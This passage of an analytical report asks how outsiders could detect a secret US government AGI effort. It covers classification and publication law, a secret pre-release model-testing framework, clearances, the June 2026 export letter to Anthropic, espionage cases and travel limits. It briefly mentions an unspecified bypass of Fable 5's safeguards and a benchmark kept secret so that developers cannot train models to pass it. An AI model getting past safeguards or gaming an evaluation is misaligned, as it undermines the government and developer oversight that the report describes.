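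The comparison with AI has other limits. Inspectors count plutonium by the kilogram, but a trained model can be copied without anything going missing. Baker thinks specialized AI chips could play a role in a treaty similar to that of nuclear material, because they are physical and large training runs need thousands of them, but he considers algorithms and data harder to track. Buying chips is also less revealing than buying the calcium was, because companies all over the world buy them for ordinary business. Biopreparat may be a closer parallel than any bomb project, because a civilian industry would have needed the same equipment and staff and much of the same science.

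Perhaps the largest difference is what outsiders are trying to find out. Flyorov and the calcium analysts wanted to know whether anyone was building a bomb. Companies announce that they are trying to build AGI, so the secret would be that a government had begun to set the goal and command the resources. Truman's problem was closer to this than the calcium analysts' was, because he knew about the site near Pasco but could not find out what it was for.

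## Classification and limits on publication

US federal law gives officials no general power to declare a company's own research secret. To hide AGI research, the government would first need some legal authority over it. It can get that authority in several ways, most of which create paperwork that outsiders can sometimes find.

### Secrecy by contract

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for classifying information. It was still in force in 2025, though any president can replace it. Information must meet four conditions to be classified. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The official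 must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

A training method that a frontier developer invents at its own expense normally doesn't meet the second condition, even if it could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Research done under a government contract does meet it, because the company is producing that research for the government. Even then, the order forbids officials to classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

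The Defense Department usually sets out a contract's secrecy requirements in a form called a DD 254, which specifies the level of secret information involved and the classification guide the company must follow. Officials write the guide, which lists which facts about a programme are secret and for how long. Company staff apply it to their documents. If the guide doesn't cover a discovery that they believe should be secret, they must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide.

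An agency can also limit publication without classifying anything. A standard Defense Department clause forbids contractors from releasing even unclassified information about the work without written approval, with exceptions for material already public and for work that officials have accepted as fundamental research. Such a clause would be some evidence of mobilization if it appeared in a contract with a university laboratory that used to publish freely.

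A classified contract with a frontier developer is weak evidence of a state AGI effort, because these companies already do classified work. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first AI company with frontier models on classified government networks. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. A DD 254 would be a strong sign of a state AGI effort if it covered methods for training the company's next model, but no sign of one if it covered installing a chatbot on a secret network. However, an agency that negotiates privately with a single company does not have to publish the form.

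### Nuclear data and the models that contain it

Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain nuclear information is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a student working alone from public sources. No contract or official decision is needed. This information, legally called Restricted Data, covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to disclose it.

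Zhang and Henderson think this doctrine could apply to AI models. If people can extract weapon designs from publicly downloadable weights, those weights might have been secret ever since training put the information there. With a closed model, the company can filter the answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to find out what its model produces. Zhang and Henderson add that a company that has publicly warned about such risks would find it hard to claim it had no reason to expect harm.

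Even on this broad reading, the Act doesn't make AI research in general secret. A better way of training models is not data about nuclear weapons, even if one of the resulting models could design a bomb. The Act therefore lets officials restrict certain model outputs, and perhaps some open releases, but not the methods that a state AGI effort would most want to hide.

Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. They argue that agencies would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to authorize decisions of great economic and political importance. Such a bill would give outsiders early warning. But Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the Manhattan Project's bombs were used,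 so the absence of a bill is only weak evidence that no secret effort exists.

### Patents and university research

The government can impose secrecy on a private invention if the inventor applies for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. It can renew the order every year for as long as the agency asks. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

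In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had designed. He and his university objected publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. Outsiders usually see only the yearly totals of such orders, which the Patent Office releases in response to records requests. More than 5,000 have been in force in recent years. The totals separately count orders on inventions in which the government has no stake. A jump in that category would suggest new official interest in some private technology, but wouldn't show which one. An AI developer can also keep a training method as a trade secret and never apply for a patent, so the totals could stay flat throughout a state AGI effort.

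National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985, gives university research some protection against restrictions on publication. It set a federal policy of leaving the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and using classification where national security requires control. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The directive distinguishes it from proprietary research, which includes most of what frontier developers do.

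The directive therefore does little to keep frontier research open, but it makes secrecy at universities easier to notice. An agency that followed it would have to tell a university that a project was classified, so that the university could accept or refuse the work. Many American universities refuse classified work on campus, so one sign of secrecy would be a project moving from a campus to a closed laboratory. Revoking the directive would also be noticeable, because university lawyers cite it when they negotiate research contracts.

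### What the courts would allow

Mark and Scher expect a rule classifying private AI research to face a serious constitutional challenge. They regard it as a classic prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it is published. American courts presume that such bans violate the First Amendment, so the government must show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think academic research has firm protection, while courts might treat commercial research as a less protected kind of speech.

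Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They cite, among other evidence, a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a licensing rule that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. A district court accepted that software can be speech. The appeals court, as Mark and Scher describe it, excluded object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, from its ruling. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question is unsettled. Weights resemble object code because people don't read them to learn ideas. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop its researchers from explaining how they trained it.

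The closest precedent for suppressing private research is the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and public information. The government argued that the danger lay in certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson). By suing, it also revealed to readers that Morland had got something important right. The judge granted a preliminary injunction with some apprehension. About six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper had printed similar information, the government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article. No higher court ruled on whether information can be classified from the moment it is created.

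The U.S. government can avoid most First Amendment challenges to limits on publication by getting researchers to agree to secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a promise by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his writings for review before publication. An AI researcher who signed a similar agreement would have a much weaker First Amendment claim. Officials therefore have reason to prefer contracts and voluntary arrangements to an outright ban, and those arrangements are harder for outsiders to see.

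### Which traces come before the secrecy

Some of these traces appear before research goes dark, but outsiders may not see them in time.

| Trace | When it arises | When outsiders are likely to learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| A bill to classify AI research | Before the secrecy | At once |
| A new classification order, or the repeal of NSDD-189 | Before the secrecy or on the same day | At once, if the president publishes it |
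| A security or publication clause in a contract | Before the work starts | At once if the agency advertises the work, otherwise perhaps never |
| A new classification guide | Before the work or soon after it starts | Years later, if at all |
| A patent secrecy order | After the invention | In a yearly total that omits the subject |
| A lawsuit to stop publication | After the research | Usually within days |
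| Withdrawn or missing papers | After the secrecy begins | Over months, as readers notice |

A bill is the clearest early sign, but also the one a secretive government has most reason to avoid. The number of withdrawn papers needs to be compared with the normal rate, because researchers often withdraw work after finding a mistake. Mistakes would be a less likely explanation if researchers at different institutions withdrew several papers on the same method at once.

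### The testing framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to develop a secret test for frontier models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Trump said at the time that he did not want to slow innovation.

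The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", a small group of customers who get a model before the public does. The government would help select these partners.

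The benchmark easily meets the ownership condition for classification because government staff produce it. They also have an ordinary reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would show attackers what the NSA considers dangerous and let developers train their models specifically to pass it.

Within days, another restriction affected the government's own researchers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the unit. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked officials to let it publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If the reports were right, a simple instruction was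 enough to stop a government laboratory from publishing. Outsiders noticed quickly because the unit had been publishing.

Officials finished the framework by the start of August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed. On 4 August they presented it to a group including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

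Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told her that neither term was clearly defined. Officials wanted models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials also told companies they might later add models with downloadable weights, according to people who knew about the meeting.

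Critics on the left and right objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that officials were concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the large companies had read the rules. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticizes the hidden threshold. The European Union can also demand access to models, but under a published law.

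Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Keeping the test questions secret protects the test, but it's less clear what foreign governments would gain from knowing how an American company applies to take it.

The White House answers that participation is voluntary. The order rules out using its framework section to require licensing or government clearance before release, so the company still legally decides whether to release a model. Defenders of the secrecy also told Mitchell that the document was still changing and that national security was at stake.

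Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) rejects this account and claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without any legal authority. That claim goes further than the public evidence, because nobody has shown that officials blocked a release under the framework. But a company might hesitate to refuse a request from a government that had recently used export controls against Anthropic. According to Harris and Cho, the Commerce Department imposed those controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Analysts at RUSI draw the same lesson, that a government can require companies to provide what it now invites them to offer.

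Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for expedited disclosure on 1 September (*Complaint*, 2026). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October officials refused to release the framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they refused despite a September agreement with the group.

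Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the refusal. Bot Mutiny, a small website, read the government's letter and its index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. They include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, a seven-page draft of the executive order from May, and 28 messages, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify partners cleared for early access. The framework remained unpublished at the start of November, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

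The messages about trusted partners listed in the index begin on 25 June, about five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already clearing partners for early access while still writing the rules. They claimed that both the framework and the messages fall under an exemption that covers only properly classified information. They wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which is close to the "exceptionally grave damage" that Executive Order 13526 requires for Top Secret, its highest level.

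If the framework was already classified at the time of the August meeting, the company staff who saw it should have needed security clearances. Alternatively, officials may have classified it later. The 2009 order allows this even after someone has requested a document, provided a senior official takes part. Bot Mutiny's account gives no date for the classification.

The framework is weak evidence of a state AGI effort. It gives the government an early look at models that companies chose to build, and the testing covers cyber capabilities, not progress towards AGI. If the government withdrew, the companies would keep their goals, money and machines. An ordinary wish to protect networks from powerful hacking tools explains most of what is public about the framework.

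The limits on employees' access fit that picture less well, because they would give officials some control over how a developer uses its own model. A short review before launch could justify them, but they would be much stronger evidence of mobilization if they continued after the review or if the government kept the model's weights. The missing text might settle both points, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither officials nor companies have to disclose a review's results, or even that it took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

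### Why developers publish less

Frontier developers limited what they disclosed long before the 2026 order. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, and its policy director at the time, Jack Clark, warned that the technology could be used for disinformation. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size, design or training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying generative AI papers that it considered strategic.

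AI developers also appear to be disclosing less about their products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led group, scores developers on what they disclose about matters such as training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies. The index does not measure the number or quality of research papers.

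Competition explains this pattern well. The decline was gradual, began years before the government set up a secret testing process, and was sharpest for methods that a rival could copy into its own product. Suppose developers would publish less in 90% of worlds without a state AGI effort and in 95% of worlds with one (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which raises a 10% probability of such an effort to only 10.5%. Commercial competition did not explain the missing physics papers that Flyorov noticed.

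A change in which kinds of research go unpublished would be more informative than a further fall in total publications. A company has little commercial reason to withhold work that brings it prestige without helping its competitors, such as pure mathematics or studies of older models. It would also be unusual for fierce rivals to stop publishing on the same subject in the same month, or for their university co-authors to stop too.

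An episode in early December 2026 comes closer to this than the general decline does. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the NSA announced that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and companies that met on 3 December repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A company would normally be eager to claim such a result, so competition is a poor explanation for the missing details.

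A better explanation is the standard practice in computer security, where researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw until users have had time to fix it. The companies were also urging everyone to adopt stronger encryption, which fits this explanation. If that is the reason, the details should appear once the new encryption is in place. Government control would become a more likely explanation if the details stayed secret long after that, or if one of the discoverers reported a secrecy order, as Davida did in 1978.

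## Clearances, vetting and travel limits for researchers

Before officials can share classified information with a researcher, the government must grant a security clearance, which is a finding that the researcher can be trusted with it. The process takes months and involves many people outside the secret work, so it could be one of the earlier signs of a state AGI effort.

### How a researcher gets a clearance

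People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, because an agency must first need them to see classified information. For a company employee, this normally means the employer has a classified contract or is about to get one. The agency, or another contractor that already does classified work, sponsors the company for a facility clearance, which is the government's approval of the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a Pentagon body, then examines who owns the company and whether foreigners can influence it, and clears its senior managers. If the company will store classified material on its own premises, it also needs approved storage, and the most sensitive intelligence requires a specially built room.

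The company can then nominate staff who need access. Each one fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records, and for a Top Secret clearance they usually interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials weigh the findings against published guidelines. Staff need further approval to see intelligence about sources and methods, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). They also need approval for each special access programme, a project whose managers keep their own list of who may know about it. The Department of Energy runs a parallel clearance system for nuclear weapons data.

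In late 2024 and early 2025, the fastest 90% of new Top Secret cases for contractors took roughly eight months, and comparable Secret cases took four or five. At that pace, a research team due to begin Top Secret work in September would have to file its forms in January, and its employer would need a sponsor before then. Background interviews also alert researchers' acquaintances. If investigators spoke to five acquaintances of each of 200 researchers, up to 1,000 people, many of them in the same small field, would learn that someone they knew was being cleared.

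A government in a hurry could reduce clearance delays by granting interim access while investigations continue, and companies can hire people who already have clearances. But few leading AI researchers have come from defence work, so a project that wanted the people who train the best models would have to clear most of them from scratch.

Many researchers could not get a clearance, because only US citizens are eligible. An agency can give a non-citizen with rare expertise a limited access authorization, which doesn't extend to Top Secret. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that in July 2023 roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Some of these researchers are citizens by birth or naturalization, so the share without citizenship is lower. Still, a frontier developer that restricted its training work to cleared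 citizens would clearly have to break up its teams, and colleagues would notice.

Governments do bend these rules for people they badly want. In July 1943 General Groves ordered that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was already running the Los Alamos laboratory, be cleared without delay, regardless of what security officers had on file about his communist associations. An AGI effort might make exceptions for a few dozen foreign researchers, so their continued presence on a project would not prove that it was unclassified.

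### Whose clearance matters

A developer that sells to the Pentagon needs cleared staff to install its models on secret networks, talk to customers there and fix what breaks. It probably also wants some executives and policy staff cleared so that officials can brief them on threats. None of these people has to know how to train a model. Selling to the Pentagon gives a developer less reason to clear its training team, because customers can use a model without meeting the people who made it.

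Clearances for training researchers are stronger evidence of a state AGI effort than clearances for sales and support staff, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a developer would have a 95% chance of clearing its sales and support staff if there were an effort and an 80% chance if there were not. Learning that it had cleared them would raise a 10% probability of an effort to about 12%. If the chances of it clearing most of its training researchers were 60% with an effort and 10% without one, learning that it had done so would raise the same 10% to 40%.

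Job advertisements are the easiest evidence to find. In a post for a *Personnel Security Specialist*, OpenAI describes a team that gets employees the clearances and briefings they need for classified government work, with a "high-volume operational queue" for the specialist to handle. OpenAI suggests that the job would suit someone with Top Secret eligibility, current SCI access and experience with special access programmes. So OpenAI has, or expects soon to have, many cleared employees, and some of them may work on very sensitive projects. The post refers to government customers throughout and doesn't indicate which teams the employees come from. Any defence contractor might place a similar advertisement. Sales to the government would be a much less likely explanation for an advertisement that asked for a Top Secret clearance from someone who designs training runs.

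The government does not publish a general list of cleared facilities, so outsiders mostly learn of facility approvals when companies mention them to attract staff or customers. Foreign investment can make an approval more visible. If foreign owners have too much influence over a company, the government can require it to do classified work through a separate subsidiary with government-approved American directors. Several frontier developers have taken money from Gulf state funds, so a new subsidiary of this kind would be surprising only if the developer planned to move its main training group into it.

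Staff can also move from companies into government. Federal law lets the Defense Department exchange employees with companies for limited periods, while the company keeps paying its own employees. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer and was then advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Only McGrew had recently managed frontier research. The army announced the commissions with a ceremony, and press accounts put the commitment at about 120 hours a year, which is too little for a crash programme.

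A larger reserve may follow. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump in June, gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until early October, to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. A summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises "top non-governmental experts". Agencies could call on these experts for an AGI effort, but equally for help with a cyberattack or a difficult procurement. The members' names and hours would be better evidence of an AGI effort. If researchers from rival companies took leave in the same month and reported to the same place, that would look like a consortium forming.

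Researchers who stop publishing or attending conferences are a later and less reliable sign. People also leave public view because they have joined a secretive start-up, become managers or had children. Clearances add a specific reason to skip foreign conferences, since holders must report private foreign travel in advance and their agency can refuse it. A single cancelled trip means little, but it would be stronger evidence if most of one training team stopped travelling abroad while colleagues on other teams kept travelling.

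### The export letter of June 2026

A government can also control who works on a model without requiring security clearances. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that briefly blocked the company's foreign employees from accessing its best models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to general customers with extra safeguards and limited Claude Mythos 5 to selected organizations (Forrest, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, 2026). Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a separately approved licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

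The requirement applied to Anthropic's staff through the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Giving it to a Canadian researcher in San Francisco therefore counted as exporting it to Canada. Permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, so the letter's wording divided Anthropic's staff differently than a clearance requirement would have, because clearances require citizenship.

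Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the directive covered the company's foreign employees. According to Just Security, the company had no way to screen users by nationality. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that day and left its other models running. Several days later, some employees were still debating what the government wanted, and one asked at what point "does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?", as quoted in NDTV's *US Order on AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

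Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that he gave no details. It understood that someone had shown officials a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the method had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The administration says, in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Amazon raised concerns about the safeguards and Anthropic did not respond seriously.

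Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that he had the authority. The rule he cited covers military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but he restricted foreigners from every country. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology to that customer. The essay makes an exception for employees who work directly with the weights, because access to weights probably is a release. If that is right, the letter had its strongest legal basis in controlling which foreign researchers may handle a model.

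Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organizations, which he reserved the right to change at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that the company promised officials access to models before release and resources for joint safety research.

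The lockout is weak evidence of a state AGI effort. A government that wanted to take over Anthropic's research would be unlikely to start by sending home many of the people who do it. The dispute concerned the safeguards on a product already on sale, and it was over in 18 days. The process also looks improvised. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* raised the possibility that the action was political retribution for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. It also pointed out that applying the same rule to every developer could make frontier AI unprofitable or even illegal to build, because so many foreigners work on it.

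It does show how quickly officials could sort a developer's staff. If Lutnick had instead written about the weights of an unreleased model, left the rule in place, and issued licences to named researchers one at a time, the government would have been choosing who worked on the model, which is close to directing the project.

Outsiders would also have learned more slowly of a letter about an unreleased model, because it would have affected no customers. The first people to notice would have been the foreign employees who could no longer log in. Lutnick's letter was confidential, but it became widely known within hours because millions of customers lost a product. Reuters had seen a copy by the Monday, and Bloomberg published the text on the Tuesday. Even so, when House members wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June, they relied on "publicly available accounts" and experts for their understanding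 of what the department had done (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, from Rep. Liccardo's office).

### Vetting without a clearance

Before June, officials had considered a broader rule that would bar foreign employees of all American developers from accessing frontier models, according to Just Security, which cites a report by The Information. Industry objections reportedly kept it out of the 2 June executive order. Although this account is second-hand and the proposal was rejected, the account suggests that the lockout at Anthropic was more than a drafting accident, since someone in the administration had already wanted that result.

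The White House took a softer approach in NSPM-11, which President Trump issued on 5 June, a week before the letter. He told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The help "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, guarding data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting". That wording lets officials carry out the instruction without vetting anyone, and the clause requires nothing of the companies.

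Vetting can serve some of the purposes of a security clearance without the same legal preconditions. A company doesn't need a classified contract to check its employees more closely, and it can vet foreigners as well as citizens. Just Security proposes matching the checks to the harm each person could do. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with official watch lists. Those who question unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would face a review of their travel, business ties and contacts abroad. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continued monitoring.

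California law gives developers a reason to want the government's help with vetting. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose what the inquiry covers, get the person's written consent, and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Under NSPM-11, agencies could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation.

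That arrangement would be hard to see from outside. The employee might never learn why a transfer fell through, and the company could truthfully say that it made the decision itself. A developer might also need individual export licences for foreign staff in the most sensitive jobs. These leave more records, but few are public. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and that person must stay away from the controlled work while officials review the application. Just Security notes that existing exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries but not of China, and that the policy for military technology is to refuse Chinese nationals.

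A provision of Congress's Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an AI security playbook covering the protection of model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances. The site illustrates the provision with an imagined programme in which the government builds advanced AI in a highly secure environment and cleared engineers control access. Working through such a plan would better prepare officials for a state effort, but governments make many plans that they never carry out.

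The key question is whether the company or the government makes the final decision about who works on a model. Companies that ask the FBI whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service are protecting their property. If an agency could veto the people who train a model, and did so at several developers, the vetting would look much more like government control of the work.

### Spies as the ordinary explanation

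Frontier developers have good reason to vet their staff even without a government project. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the complaint, as reported in the National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, staff found an encrypted audio recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room, which he had no permission to enter. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and checked behind the television, and later that day security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

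Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with espionage, and they have not publicly established that the Saudi government was involved. A Reuters story in The Indian Express, citing a court filing, reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that he searched for documents on OpenAI executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The allegations remain unproven. If they are true, he may have been helping a state, a future employer or himself.

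The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called the protection of American superintelligence one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the case showed why President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force was important, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. These statements show that the government regards the companies' research as a national asset. They are weak evidence of who sets the research goals, since the FBI also investigates thefts of seed corn and paint formulas from private companies.

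An earlier case had a clearer link to China. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of taking AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies (*Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). A jury convicted him in January 2026.

The timing of the companies' own security measures fits this explanation, because they tend to follow break-ins and embarrassments. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 an outsider got into the company's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo that year titled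 "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun limiting which employees could discuss sensitive projects and had added fingerprint checks at some doors, after suspecting the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. In July 2026 three security researchers broke into employees' accounts and reached some of the company's code, and in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

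OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work outside the main code store, under strict controls. But if the employees are even roughly right, the history is mild evidence against a long-running secret state programme at the company, because officials who had made OpenAI part of one in 2023 would probably not have let so many people read so much for three more years. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

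Tighter security at a frontier developer is therefore about as likely without a government mobilization as with one. Restrictions that did not follow a recent theft would be stronger evidence of mobilization. So would rules that kept a company's own executives out of part of its research, because executives worried only about spies would not agree to them.

### Who may leave the country

Travel limits restrict the spread of what a researcher knows, much as publication limits restrict the spread of papers. In the United States they mostly come with a clearance, and the usual penalty for ignoring them is losing it. The government has stronger powers, such as revoking or refusing a passport, but rarely uses them. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. In 1952 the department refused a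 passport to the chemist Linus Pauling, who wanted to attend a scientific meeting in London. It did so because of his politics, so the refusal was not a sign of secret chemistry research.

China has broader legal powers and uses them more often. Its exit law lets officials stop citizens from leaving if their departure might harm national security or interests. Its secrecy law requires people who handle state secrets to get approval before going abroad, and restricts them for a period after they leave the job. Many local governments, state companies and schools also hold their employees' passports, so a held passport is much less unusual there than it would be in the United States.

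The instructions to AI staff are known only from press reports. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. This was more advice than a ban, and those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and describe on their return whom they had met. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal what Chinese companies could do, and that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as they believed it had done with Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018.

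The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely, and that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. The timing is suggestive because DeepSeek had become famous only that January, with its R1 model. If the report is right, the restrictions covered people who train frontier models, the group that matters most here. But High-Flyer is a private company, and it is unclear whether officials told it to hold the passports.

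Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Its founders started it in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026 the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on exports and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had called two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then told them not to leave the country. In late April China's planning agency publicly ordered the parties to cancel the sale. The government announced the review and the cancellation order itself, but the account of the exit bans relies on the newspaper's sources.

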